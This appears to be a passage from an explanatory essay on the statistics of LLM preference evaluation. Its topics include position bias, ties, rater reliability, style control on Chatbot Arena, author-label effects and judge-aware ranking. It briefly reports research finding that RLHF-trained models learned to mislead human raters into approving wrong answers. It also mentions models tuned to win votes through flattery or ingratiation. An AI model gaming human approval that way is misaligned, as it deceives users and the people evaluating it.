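High consistency limits how much position can have affected these votes, but it doesn't rule out a leaning toward one position. A judge with a c of −0.5 would choose the first of two equally good answers 69% of the time. But if one answer is so much better that an unbiased judge would choose it 98% of the time, this biased judge would still give the same verdict in both orders 93% of the time. *PARIKSHA* included models of very different quality, so many of its pairs were probably easy. The overall split between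 first and second answers is better evidence, because each model appeared equally often in each position. People showed no particular preference for either position.

The answers were much more similar in the third study, *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), where people compared two versions of a chatbot's answer that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. Leaving out ties, people chose the left-hand version 50.8% of the time when the advertisement carried a "sponsored" label and 50.9% when it didn't. For overall preference, the effect of order was not significant in either condition.

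An even split could also arise if some annotators prefer the left-hand answer and others prefer the right-hand one. Their biases would cancel in the overall share but would still pull every win rate towards 50%. The share of left-hand choices had a standard deviation of 5 to 6 percentage points across annotators. With about 49 comparisons per annotator, chance alone might produce that much variation, so there is no clear sign of opposing biases.

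In all these studies, people could go back and forth between the answers. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) instead presented the answers one after the other. Half the participants read them and the other half heard a synthetic voice read them aloud. The participants rated each answer from 1 to 100 with a slider that didn't show the number, then chose a winner or a tie. The analysis included 94 people and 100 pairs of answers.

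Participants rated the second answer 2.6 points higher than the first, with no significant difference between reading and listening. This recency effect seems to come from presenting the answers in sequence rather than from sound. When participants named a winner, the median gap between their two ratings was 34 points for text and 20 for audio, so recency should reverse only close decisions. Researchers can avoid sequential presentation with text by showing the answers side by side, but they can't do this with speech.

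Model judges are often less stable than the human judges in *PARIKSHA*. The eight models that Ai and colleagues tested changed their verdict after a swap in 31.4% of cases on average, and the model judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) did so in 35.2%.

### Ties as a second criterion

Many preference studies also let judges say "tie". A judge then needs two cut-offs on the scale of differences. The judge chooses A if A's answer is better by more than a certain margin, chooses B if B's is better by more than that margin, and otherwise says "tie". Position bias moves both cut-offs in the same direction, while a greater readiness to say "tie" moves them apart.

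Let t be the margin, measured in standard deviations of the difference. For a judge without position bias,

share of votes for A = Φ(d'/√2 − t)

share of votes for B = Φ(−d'/√2 − t)

The table shows the effect of increasing the margin while the systems stay the same, with a d' of 0.71 as in the earlier example.

| Margin t | A wins | Tie | B wins | A's win rate without ties | A's win rate with ties as half a win |
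|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 0% | 31% | 69% | 69% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 17% | 23% | 73% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 34% | 16% | 76% | 67% |
| 1 | 31% | 62% | 7% | 82% | 62% |

A could win 69% of votes or 31%, depending only on how readily the judges say "tie". Leaving out the ties makes A look better as the tie margin grows, because only the clearest differences remain and A wins most of those. Counting each tie as half a win for each system makes A's lead look smaller. In the last row, A leads by about 270 Elo points when ties are left out and 86 when they count as half-wins, compared with 140 if the judges never say "tie".

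We can recover both quantities if we keep the three kinds of vote separate:

d' = [z(share for A) − z(share for B)] / √2

t = −[z(share for A) + z(share for B)] / 2

In the third row, the z values are 0 and −1, which give a d' of 0.71 and a t of 0.5. Both shares have to be percentages of all votes, including ties. If the study shows the pairs in both orders, there are four such percentages and only three unknowns (d', the position bias and the margin), so we can also check whether the model fits.

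Counting ties as half a win usually seems to do little harm on Chatbot Arena. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) analyses 1.37 million votes from the site, of which 20.4% were ties. In the table, a similar share of ties (17%) barely changes the win rate calculated this way. However, 20.4% is an average, and some pairs of models will have many more ties than others.

Arena also lets voters say that both answers are bad. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) leaves these votes out and counts ordinary ties as half a win. A "both bad" vote depends on whether each answer meets an acceptable standard, not on how close the two are, so it adds another criterion, similar to the one in a two-party test.

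Statisticians have added ties to the Bradley-Terry model in two ways. Rao and Kupper's version, from 1967, uses a margin like the one above. Davidson's version, from 1970, which Ai and colleagues use, instead makes the three outcomes proportional to

vA for A, vB for B, and ν√(vA · vB) for a tie

where vA and vB are the strengths and ν is the readiness to say "tie". The ratio of A's wins to B's wins is then vA/vB whatever the value of ν. If Davidson's model is right, leaving out the ties doesn't bias the win rate. If the model with a margin is right, it does. Researchers could find out by asking some judges to use "tie" freely and others to use it sparingly, and checking whether A's share of the remaining votes changes.

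Judges can differ greatly in how often they answer "tie". *LLMAdBench* asked judges which of two versions of an answer better preserved its usefulness apart from the advertisement. When the advertisement had no label, GPT-5.4 answered "tie" for 3% of pairs and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 91% of the same pairs. The two models may have understood the question differently, since the rest of the answer was the same in both versions. Whatever the reason, such different tie rates would make their win rates hard to compare.

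People in *PARIKSHA* said "tie" more often than the GPT-4 judge. When people had marked both answers as containing made-up information, GPT-4 picked a winner in 87% of cases and people in 53%. GPT-4's smaller margin for calling a tie explains only part of this gap, because GPT-4 also often failed to notice the made-up information. To test whether GPT-4 favoured its own answers, Watts and colleagues compared its rank on the human and GPT-4 leaderboards instead of its win rate, which fewer ties alone could have changed.

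Broukhim and colleagues conclude that people who listen to answers need a smaller difference before they name a winner. When participants chose a winner, their two ratings differed by an average of 41.7 points for text and 27.9 for audio. The smaller gap for audio could mean that listeners need less of a difference, but the average gap also depends on how different the answers seem. If listeners did need less of a difference, their ratings should also have been closer when they called a tie, but the average gap in ties was slightly larger for audio (3.9 points) than for text (3.3).

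The figures therefore fit at least as well with the idea that answers seem more alike when heard than when read. In a follow-up experiment, the most expressive synthetic voice closed about 61% of the gap between audio and text, which partly supports this idea. But the gap remained with two other voices from different speakers, so a monotonous voice is probably not the whole explanation.

A study can also leave out the tie option. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues did this to discourage annotators from avoiding a choice and to make them look more closely at small differences. Annotators could refuse to choose only if neither answer was valid. Even so, 22% of tasks ended without a winner because the annotators' ratings averaged about zero. A forced choice also allows more position bias, which matters most when the answers are close. Of the 5.1-point difference between the two positions, 3.7 points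 came from tasks where the overall verdict was only "slightly better".

### How reliable is one person's judgment?

A single vote is still imprecise after correcting for position and ties. Broukhim and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, here the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the answers. For one person's rating, it was 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio, a difference that was not significant. More than two thirds of the variation therefore came from differences between raters and from noise.

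Averaging over several people helps. If one person's rating has a reliability of r, the average of k people's ratings has a reliability of

k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

With about nine people per answer, this gives the values the study reports, 0.74 for text and 0.81 for audio. With three people, it gives only 0.49 and 0.58. Many preference datasets have one vote per pair, which is enough to compare two systems over thousands of pairs but gives little information about any one pair.

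Agreement looks much higher in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, mostly because of how the researchers selected the data. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.49 for the raw preferences. It rose to 0.84 after they kept only the three most similar ratings for each task and dropped the tasks where even these differed widely, and to 0.88 after they also removed the tasks without a winner. Keeping similar ratings is bound to raise agreement, so the higher figures don't show that the remaining preferences are closer to what most people like.

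Reliable averages can also disagree. Broukhim and colleagues calculated which answer in each pair had the higher average rating, separately for readers and listeners. The two groups had the same winner in only 53 of the 100 pairs, hardly more than chance. If they had liked the same answers and differed only by noise, we would expect them to agree on about 78 pairs, given reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.81. That estimate is probably somewhat high, because part of the reliability comes from differences between prompts, which don't help to pick a winner within a pair.

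Position bias and ties can't easily explain the disagreement, because the study balanced the order of the answers and chose winners by average rating rather than by votes. Listeners and readers disagreed on 68% of the prompts that made sense only with the previous turn of the conversation, compared with 35% of the others. In their written reasons, listeners more often mentioned help for the user, while readers more often mentioned detail. So the d' between two systems can change, and even change sign, when people hear the same words instead of reading them.

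## Which influences on preference look like quality?

Showing each pair of answers in both orders exposes position bias, but not an influence that always favours the same system. If judges like long answers and one system always writes them, that system wins extra votes in either position, just as it would if its answers were better.

Suppose systems A and B differ in only one way, which adds 0.5 standard deviations to the judges' impression of an answer. The table shows how the judges would vote under each of three possible causes.

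| What adds the 0.5 | Judges choose "first" when A is first | Judges choose "first" when B is first | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's answers are better | 64% | 36% | 0.50 | 0 |
| A's answers are longer, and judges like length | 64% | 36% | 0.50 | 0 |
| The answer comes first | 64% | 64% | 0 | −0.35 |

Unlike position bias, which moves the criterion and leaves d' at zero, a preference for longer answers increases d' and leaves the criterion unchanged. Longer answers produce exactly the same votes as better ones would, so no calculation based on these votes can separate length from quality, a problem statisticians call confounding. A million more votes would only make the 64% more precise.

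Developers have an incentive to exploit influences on preference that look like quality. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an April 2025 statement in which the operators of Chatbot Arena said that Meta's Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operators published over 2,000 of its contests and promised to add the version Meta had released. A win rate can't show whether customizing a model for voters made its answers more useful, more ingratiating, or both.

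### Adjusting for length and style

One remedy relies on the fact that few systems write the longer answer every time. In this invented example, A usually does:

| | Votes | A wins |
|---|---|---|
| A's answer is longer | 800 | 60% |
| B's answer is longer | 200 | 40% |
| All votes | 1,000 | 56% |

We can add length to the Bradley-Terry model as if it were a competitor with a strength of its own:

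log-odds that A wins = (βA − βB) + γ · x

Here x is 1 when A's answer is longer and −1 when B's is, and γ is the amount that being longer adds to an answer's log-odds of winning. A win rate of 60% means log-odds of 0.405, and 40% means −0.405. The two rows therefore give βA − βB + γ = 0.405 and βA − βB − γ = −0.405. Solving these gives γ = 0.405 and βA = βB, so A's whole lead comes from length, and its adjusted win rate is 50%.

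If A's answer had been longer in every vote, there would be one equation for two unknowns, so the method needs votes in which the usual difference in length is smaller or reversed. It also assumes that length has the same effect for every system, so researchers can estimate γ from all pairs together.

*Polyrating* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) applied this idea to votes from Chatbot Arena and to a separate set of verdicts by model judges. It estimated how many rating points each feature of an answer was worth. The table gives the average effect in a single comparison, which depends on how much the two answers typically differ in that feature.

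| Feature | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +41 | +48 |
| Readability | +11 | −4 |
| Positive sentiment | +8 | 0 |
| Repetition | −5 | +9 |
| Formality | −15 | −4 |

Length influenced people far more than any other feature, including position, which was worth under 3 points. On the usual Elo scale, 41 points correspond to a win rate of 56%, or a d' of 0.21. (The paper's printed formula uses base e instead of 10, which would give 53%.) For comparison, the best and tenth-best models on Chatbot Arena were 50 points apart.

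A model would gain 41 leaderboard points from length only if its answers were typically about twice as long as its rivals'. The comparison between human and model judges is rough, because the two groups judged answers to different requests.

The best-known adjustment of this kind is "style control", which LMSYS, the organisation then behind Chatbot Arena, introduced in August 2024. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang; LMSYS, 2024) describes the method, which adds four features to the Bradley-Terry model: the answer's length in tokens (words or parts of words) and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each feature is the difference between the two answers' values divided by the sum of those values. A difference of 20 tokens therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02).

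After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. As in *Polyrating*, length was the dominant factor, and formatting had much less effect.

The site, now called Arena, still makes such adjustments. Arena says in its *FAQ* that it uses Bradley-Terry partly because features for style control are easy to add, and it has published code that includes this extension. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a post on Arena's blog by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, introduces a similar control for sentiment because recent models write more emotionally than older ones.

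According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard stopped applying style control by default in August 2025 and returned to ordinary Bradley-Terry ratings, because style seemed to affect votes on search answers differently. The wording implies that style control was the default for ordinary chat.

In May 2026, Arena corrected for another advantage that looks like quality. It had begun turning some ordinary chats into contests partway through, by having two randomly chosen models continue the conversation. A model had an advantage if it came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena can correct for this because the same model sometimes has the advantage and sometimes doesn't. But a model that continues in a familiar style may suit the conversation better, so part of the advantage may reflect real quality.

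### Can an adjustment remove real quality?

Suppose that in the invented example, A writes longer answers when a question needs more explanation, and the added explanation makes those answers better. The votes would be the same, and the adjustment would again give A a win rate of 50%, but it would now hide a real lead. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, using the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps can make an answer both longer and better.

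An adjustment can also remove too little. A model that flatters its users keeps that advantage unless the adjustment includes a measure of flattery. The true difference in quality may therefore lie outside the range set by the raw and adjusted ratings.

Adjusting for more features does not solve the problem, because some of them are qualities people want in an answer. Dekoninck and colleagues list readability among the biases, but for most purposes an answer that is easier to read is a better answer. Whether to adjust for readability depends on what the rating is for, which can't be determined from the votes.

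An adjusted rating can be read as an estimate of which system people would prefer if both wrote answers of the same length and format. That is useful to a company that will prescribe the length and format anyway. The raw rating is probably more useful to someone who will use a model's answers as they come, as long as they share the voters' preference for longer answers.

Li and colleagues suggest randomized trials as a next step. The effect of length is difficult to test this way because shortening an answer usually removes some of its content. Changing the author's name is much easier because the text can stay the same.

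### Changing the author's name

Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, asked online workers to choose between a text by a person and one by an AI model. The texts were rewritten encyclopedia introductions, news summaries and persuasive paragraphs. Some workers saw no labels, some saw the texts correctly labeled "Human Generated" or "AI Generated", and some saw those labels swapped. Workers gave 1,800 verdicts per task in each condition.

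Swapping the author labels separates the effect of the label from the effect of the text, just as swapping the order separates out the effect of position. Let q be the advantage of the AI's text itself and b the advantage of having the "human" label, both on the d' scale. The AI's text has a d' of q + b with swapped labels and q − b with correct labels. The average of the two is q, and half their difference is b.

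| Task | AI text chosen, no labels | AI text chosen, correct labels | AI text chosen, swapped labels | Effect of text (q) | Effect of label (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| Summaries | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Persuasion | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% | 0.09 | 0.59 |

The labels affected preferences far more than the texts did. In the rewriting task, the "human" label had about three times as much effect as a typical difference in length on Chatbot Arena, although the people and tasks were very different. The same AI texts would look clearly worse or clearly better than human ones, depending only on what the workers believed about them.

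Zhu and colleagues don't report assigning workers to conditions at random. Each worker could take part in only one condition of a given task, so the groups may have differed somewhat, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of 33 percentage points. A more serious limitation is that workers saw both labels side by side, with little else to distinguish two similar texts. The labels probably mattered more to them than a label would to someone reading a single text. The side-by-side comparison also makes it impossible to tell whether workers favoured the "human" label or marked down the "AI" one.

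### Does suspicion cause dislike, or dislike cause suspicion?

Outside experiments, people often have to guess who wrote a text. Those who dislike an answer also tend to think a machine wrote it. Because these guesses are not randomly assigned labels, the suspicion may cause the dislike, the dislike may cause the suspicion, or something in the text may cause both.

In *The Moral Turing Test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024) collected answers to 60 dilemmas and everyday questions from people and from versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each answer was a yes or no with a justification. Another 230 people then guessed whether a person or an AI had written each answer and said whether they agreed with it.

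In dilemmas that required personal action, such as pushing someone off a bridge to save five others, participants agreed more with the AI's answers than with people's. But in every kind of scenario, they agreed less with answers they believed came from AI. The two results are compatible because participants often guessed wrong, identifying the source correctly for 64% of answers in one set and 71% in another.

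Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias, but they also suggest the reverse, that participants may first have agreed with an answer and then attributed it to a person to avoid the discomfort of siding with a machine. The two could also have a common cause, since the AI often argued from the number of lives saved, which could both make an answer seem machine-like and put readers off. When the researchers had GPT-3.5 shorten the answers and add typos, participants identified the source of fewer than 60% of the answers, but the link between suspecting that an AI wrote an answer and disagreeing with it did not change significantly.

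Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed a much larger dataset, from an online art test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures came from a human or an AI, then named their favourite at the end. Participants were 22 percentage points more likely to have judged a picture human if it was their favourite, after adjusting for how often each person said "human" and how human each picture looked to participants overall.

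People judged 87% of their human-made favourites and 68% of their AI-made favourites to be human-made. Other people judged the same pictures to be human-made 65% and 46% of the time. In signal detection terms, the criterion (c) was 0.66 lower for favourites, while sensitivity (d') was only 0.16 higher. People were therefore more ready to say "human" about pictures they liked, but only slightly better at telling who had made them.

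In this test, people picked their favourite after giving their verdicts, so they may have chosen it from the pictures they had already judged to be human. To check the opposite order, Chen and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Porter and Machery, in which 230 people rated each of ten poems before saying who had written it. A verdict of "human" was 11.5 percentage points more likely for each extra point on a seven-point quality scale. But the consent page stated that the study was about authorship, so readers may have begun guessing who wrote a poem before they rated it.

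If believing that AI made a picture spoils people's enjoyment of it, the link between favourites and "human" verdicts should be strongest among people who dislike AI art. The results fit this prediction. People with the lowest opinion of AI art judged their favourites to be human-made 25 percentage points more often than other pictures, compared with 17 points for those with the highest opinion. But 17 points is still a lot for people who say they like AI art, so the belief is unlikely to be the whole explanation. People may also take their own enjoyment as evidence that a human made the picture.

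Experiments that swap author labels show that a belief about the author can change how much people like a text, but they don't rule out that liking a text also changes beliefs about its author. Testing this would require changing how much people like a work without changing the evidence about who made it. Chen and colleagues suggest making people aware that some of their pleasure has an incidental source. If people had been treating that pleasure as a sign of a human author, this awareness should weaken the link between liking a work and judging it human.

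Correcting a preference score for suspected authorship is risky until someone separates the effect of suspicion on preference from the effect of answer quality on suspicion. If people suspect AI because an answer is bad, the correction would remove a real difference in quality, as an adjustment for length can.

### Checking approval against known answers

When researchers know which answers to a question are correct, they can show judges one answer at a time and ask whether it is correct. Approving a correct answer is a hit, and approving an incorrect one is a false alarm. A negative c now means that judges lean towards approving answers.

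With such a standard, an influence that adds to d' in preference votes can show up in the criterion. Suppose judges can tell right from wrong equally well in short and long answers, but trust long ones more:

| Answers | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Long | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 |

A system that writes long answers would gain approval without being right more often. Someone who saw only the votes would conclude that the system's answers were better, but comparing the votes with known answers shows that the judges have just become more lenient.

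This matters especially in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses human approval to train a model. The training rewards whatever people approve of, including mistakes they fail to notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that people approved wrong answers more often after the models were trained this way, although the models had not become better at the tasks.

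After a model is trained, people may approve more of its wrong answers because the mistakes have become harder to spot or because its answers have become more persuasive in general. Suppose people approve 80% of the model's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones before training, which gives a d' of 1.09, and approve 60% of the wrong ones afterward. If they still approve 80% of the right ones, d' has fallen to 0.59, and the mistakes have become harder to spot. If they now approve 91% of the right ones, d' is still 1.09, and the answers have only become more persuasive. Both changes are dangerous for users, but reading more carefully helps only if the mistakes are still visible.

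*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) combined a known standard with randomly assigned authorship labels. The 505 participants each rated the logic of 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a fallacy. One group read that people had written the comments, one that AI had, and two that people and AI had written them together. A fifth group was not told who had written them. In fact, people had written all the comments with help from AI.

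| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

Participants rated the sound comments about the same under every label, at 3.84 on average, but they rated the fallacious comments higher with the "human" label than with the "AI" label. This narrowed the gap between sound and fallacious comments from about 1.3 points to about 0.5. Greater leniency alone would have raised both kinds of rating, so the pattern looks like a loss of sensitivity, although we can't calculate d' from average ratings.

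The group without labels rated fallacies about as severely as the group with the "AI" label, so in this experiment the "human" label raised trust and the "AI" label did not lower it. Participants who believed people had written the comments, with or without AI assistance, also finished about three minutes sooner than the others, so they may have read less critically. The labels hardly changed the ratings that three language models, including GPT-5.2, gave the same comments.

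### Do doctors prefer the safer answer?

Medical answers can be harmful as well as wrong, so it is useful to know whether experts also prefer safer answers. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 votes by more than 736 clinicians on answers from 13 language models. The clinicians didn't know which model had written each answer, and they also scored the answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy.

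Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety. Their main evidence comes from 5,168 votes with complete scores. In 46% of these, the clinician had scored the preferred answer no higher than the rejected one for harmlessness, and in 39%, no higher for accuracy.

Most of those cases were ties, however:

| Score of the preferred answer | Harmlessness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
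| Higher | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| Equal | 42.0% | 36.9% |
| Lower | 4.0% | 2.1% |

When the two scores differed, clinicians preferred the less harmful answer 93% of the time and the more accurate one 97% of the time. Their preferences agreed closely enough with safety and accuracy to be a reasonable proxy for both. It is also reasonable to choose the clearer of two equally safe answers.

Elhassan and colleagues also compared how well different features predicted the votes, measuring fit with pseudo-R². It was 0.551 for harmlessness and accuracy together, and 0.588 for length, clarity and completeness, which they call surface features. They take this as a sign that presentation matters slightly more than safety.

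With all the features together, the fit was only 0.731, far below the sum of the two figures. Either group of features could therefore explain roughly 0.41 of the fit, while only surface features explain another 0.18 and only safety explains 0.14. This is the confounding problem again, because clear and complete answers were usually also the safer and more accurate ones. Calling completeness a surface feature is also questionable in medicine, where leaving out a warning can harm a patient.

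The comparison between models provides little evidence either way. The most popular model received a failing score for harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up. But popularity and failure rate were almost unrelated across the 12 models with published figures. The correlation calculated from those figures is about −0.06, although the paper's chart gives −0.61. The models also faced different cases. For example, only models that can process images had to read electrocardiograms, and 87% of those answers failed on accuracy.

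To make the ranking safer, Elhassan and colleagues reversed every vote in which the clinician had scored the rejected answer higher for harmlessness or accuracy. This can affect at most about 6% of the votes with complete scores. It also can't correct a mistake that influenced both the vote and the scores, since the same clinician gave both. A persuasive but dangerous answer could win the vote and also score well for safety. An independent clinician's score, or a check against treatment guidelines, could reveal such cases.

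## When judges prefer different answers, is it noise or taste?

Suppose 1,000 people each vote once and system A beats system B with 60% of the votes. This result could arise because everyone leans slightly towards A and picks it 60% of the time. The votes for B would then be noise, and in a second round about 400 people would again vote for B, but they would be a largely different set of people. The result could also arise because 600 people always prefer A and 400 always prefer B. The votes for B would then reflect taste, and the same 400 people would choose B again.

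We need a second vote from each person on the same pair to tell whether a 60/40 split comes from noise or fixed tastes. If everyone has a 60% chance of choosing A on each vote, a person chooses A twice 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and B twice 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so their two votes match 52% of the time. If tastes are fixed, each person's two votes always match.

Two different people agree 52% of the time in both cases, so taste shows up as the extra agreement that people have with themselves. Let p be the chance that a particular judge chooses A. One judge's two votes match with a probability of p² + (1 − p)², averaged over judges. For two different judges, the average of p takes the place of p. Subtracting one from the other gives

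self-agreement − agreement between judges = 2 × (variance of p across judges)

With fixed tastes, the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which gives the 48-point gap between 100% and 52%.

Real judges are not very consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. A judge who has an 80% chance of picking their favourite each time would, on average, repeat their choice at that rate (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Slight preferences were so inconsistent that the study used only the "much better" verdicts to test models.

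The 68% shows that people's votes contain a lot of noise, but not how much their tastes differ. To measure that, we would also need to know how often two different people agree on the same pairs.

Votes on different pairs can also reveal taste, as long as researchers know which votes came from the same person. Someone who picks the shorter answer in 19 of 20 pairs probably likes short answers. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that if votes aren't linked in this way, no method in a broad class, which includes maximum likelihood, can reliably estimate how much preferences vary between people, even from an enormous dataset. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) adds that unlinked votes also can't be used to sort people into groups with similar tastes.

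### Averaging over tastes

Thurstone's model can include taste if each judge has their own average preference. Let x be how much better a judge finds A's answers than B's, in standard deviations of the noise in that judge's decisions. The judge then chooses A with probability Φ(x).

Suppose x follows a normal curve across judges, with mean δ and standard deviation τ. As with judges who have different criteria in a two-party test, the two variances (τ² for taste and 1 for noise) add up, so

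overall win rate of A = Φ(δ/√(1 + τ²))

If δ is 0.5 and everyone has the same taste, A wins Φ(0.5), or 69%, of votes. If tastes vary with τ = 1, A wins only Φ(0.5/1.41), or 64%, although the average preference and the noise are the same.

The formula also shows how many different populations could lie behind the 60% win rate:

| Spread of tastes (τ) | Average preference (δ) | Judges who prefer A | Same choice when asked again |
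|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 100% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 71% | 58% |
| 1 | 0.36 | 64% | 68% |
| 2 | 0.57 | 61% | 80% |
| Very large | Very large | 60% | 100% |

Normally distributed tastes can shrink A's lead but never reverse it, while lopsided tastes can reverse it. Suppose 70% of judges prefer B by 1 unit and so choose A 16% of the time, while 30% prefer A by 3 units and choose it 99.9% of the time. A wins only 41% of votes, even though the average preference is 0.2 units in A's favour, because votes don't record how strongly the minority prefers A.

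Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many repeated votes are needed to rank systems by average preference. One vote per person reveals only the average of p, a person's probability of choosing A. Two votes also reveal the average of p², the share of people who choose A both times, and each further vote reveals the average of the next power. Two populations can match on all the observable averages and still differ in which system has the higher average preference.

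The number of repeats grows only with the logarithm of 1/gap, where the gap is the smallest difference in average preference that the ranking has to resolve. Halving the gap therefore adds a fixed number of repeats. One of their methods varies the number of repeats at random, and in simulations it averaged between 1 and 2.24 votes per person and task.

Ordinary leaderboard data contain few repeated votes from the same person. Aiyer and Shao note that Chatbot Arena's dataset from January 2024 had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average. Their proofs also assume that a person's repeated votes are independent, which fails if people remember what they chose before. Aiyer and Shao leave open whether average preference is the right goal, so someone still has to decide whether the majority's mild preference in the lopsided example should outweigh the minority's strong one.

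### Giving each judge a precision

Judges may also share the same taste but differ in how much noise their votes contain. A common way to model this gives each judge a precision, γ:

chance that the judge prefers i to j = Φ(γ(s_i − s_j))

Here s_i and s_j are the systems' scores, which are the same for all judges. If the scores differ by 0.5, a judge with a γ of 3 chooses the better system 93% of the time, one with a γ of 1 chooses it 69% of the time, and one with a γ of 0 chooses at random. Fitting the model gives more weight to precise judges. When two systems are close, one vote from a judge with a γ of 2 carries as much information as four votes from a judge with a γ of 1.

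No ranking of the systems is known in advance, so the model estimates γ from how well each judge's votes fit the ranking that all the votes produce together. Careless judges and careful judges with unusual tastes therefore both get a low γ. For this reason, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, warn against reading γ as a measure of correctness.

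Other terms can describe differences that precision misses. When A comes first, a fuller model for judge k is

chance that judge k chooses A = Φ(γ_k(s_A − s_B) + b_k + a_kA − a_kB)

The position term b_k is how much the judge favours the first answer. The affinity a_kA is how much more this judge likes A than A's shared score implies. Severity, or how harshly a judge marks, matters only when judges rate answers one at a time. In a comparison it lowers both answers' scores equally and cancels out, much as a leaning towards "human" does in a three-party test.

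Affinity can represent a bias or a taste. GPT-4 might favour answers from OpenAI's models, and a busy programmer might favour a system that writes short answers. Both have the same effect in the formula, so researchers have to decide on other grounds which affinities to remove. *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation* (2016) already separated personal preferences from position bias for online workers.

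### Which judges did the 2026 studies test?

Most recent work on judge-aware ranking used language models as judges. Xu and colleagues fitted a separate precision for each of ten model judges, using their verdicts on conversations from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 ranked first, up from third when all judges were weighted equally, and the correlation with a ranking based on human votes rose from 0.970 to 0.996.

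GPT-4's first place means little by itself, since it scored 0.728 to Claude-v1's 0.725, with confidence intervals of about 0.2 in each direction. The higher correlation with human votes is better evidence that the weights helped. In simulations where judges differed in precision, the equal-weight model also produced wrong scores with increasing confidence as votes accumulated.

*Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of disagreement that no set of precisions can explain. Answer A to a coding question is correct but terse, while answer B is polished but has a fatal bug. A coding expert prefers A 62% of the time, and two general judges each prefer it only 15% of the time. When their votes are pooled, A wins 31%, and collecting more votes only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. If all judges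 share one set of scores, a positive precision can make a judge more or less decisive, but it can't make one judge prefer A while the others prefer B.

Their model therefore adds affinities that follow a few common patterns, such as a preference for correct code over polished prose. The table shows how often three models correctly predicted votes held back from fitting. All the judges were language models.

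| Dataset | Equal weights | Precision only | Precision and affinities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 58% | 58% | 65% |
| MT-Bench | 70% | 70% | 76% |
| UltraFeedback | 61% | 62% | 70% |
| 45 recent models | 61% | 61% | 62% |

Precision hardly improved the predictions, while affinities added six to eight points on three of the four datasets. So these judges differed in what they liked, not just in how noisy they were. But a large, biased bloc of votes could still distort the model's ranking. When Yu and colleagues added a judge that always favoured the weakest third of systems and cast about as many votes as all the others combined, the new Chatbot Arena ranking had a correlation of 0.17 with the original.

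*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) fitted a model with terms for severity, position, affinity and length to GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups. The estimated affinity for models from GPT-4's own provider was 0.41 in log-odds, enough for them to win 60% of votes between equally good answers. The estimate has no confidence interval. If all the votes came from GPT-4, the model also can't separate affinity from quality, because both would help the same systems in every vote. The correction also raised the scores of the provider's models, which is odd because removing favouritism should lower them.

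Position bias in the same study was −0.165, a lean towards the second answer. The printed confidence interval, −0.253 to +0.076, includes zero, but the plus sign is probably a misprint, because an upper limit of −0.076 would centre the interval on the estimate.

One dataset in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 12,728 comparisons by 624 people, who judged which of two documents was harder to read. A model with normally distributed noise and a separate precision for each person produced a ranking whose rank correlation with the documents' known reading levels was 0.368, compared with 0.338 for the ordinary Thurstone model. Another method that allowed for differences in reliability reached only 0.339.

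Reading levels have a right answer, so disagreeing with it is an error. The gain, though small, shows that using precision can reduce noise in human judgments. It doesn't show what would happen when people prefer different chatbots, where low precision could be a sign of taste.

### Do groups of people rank systems differently?

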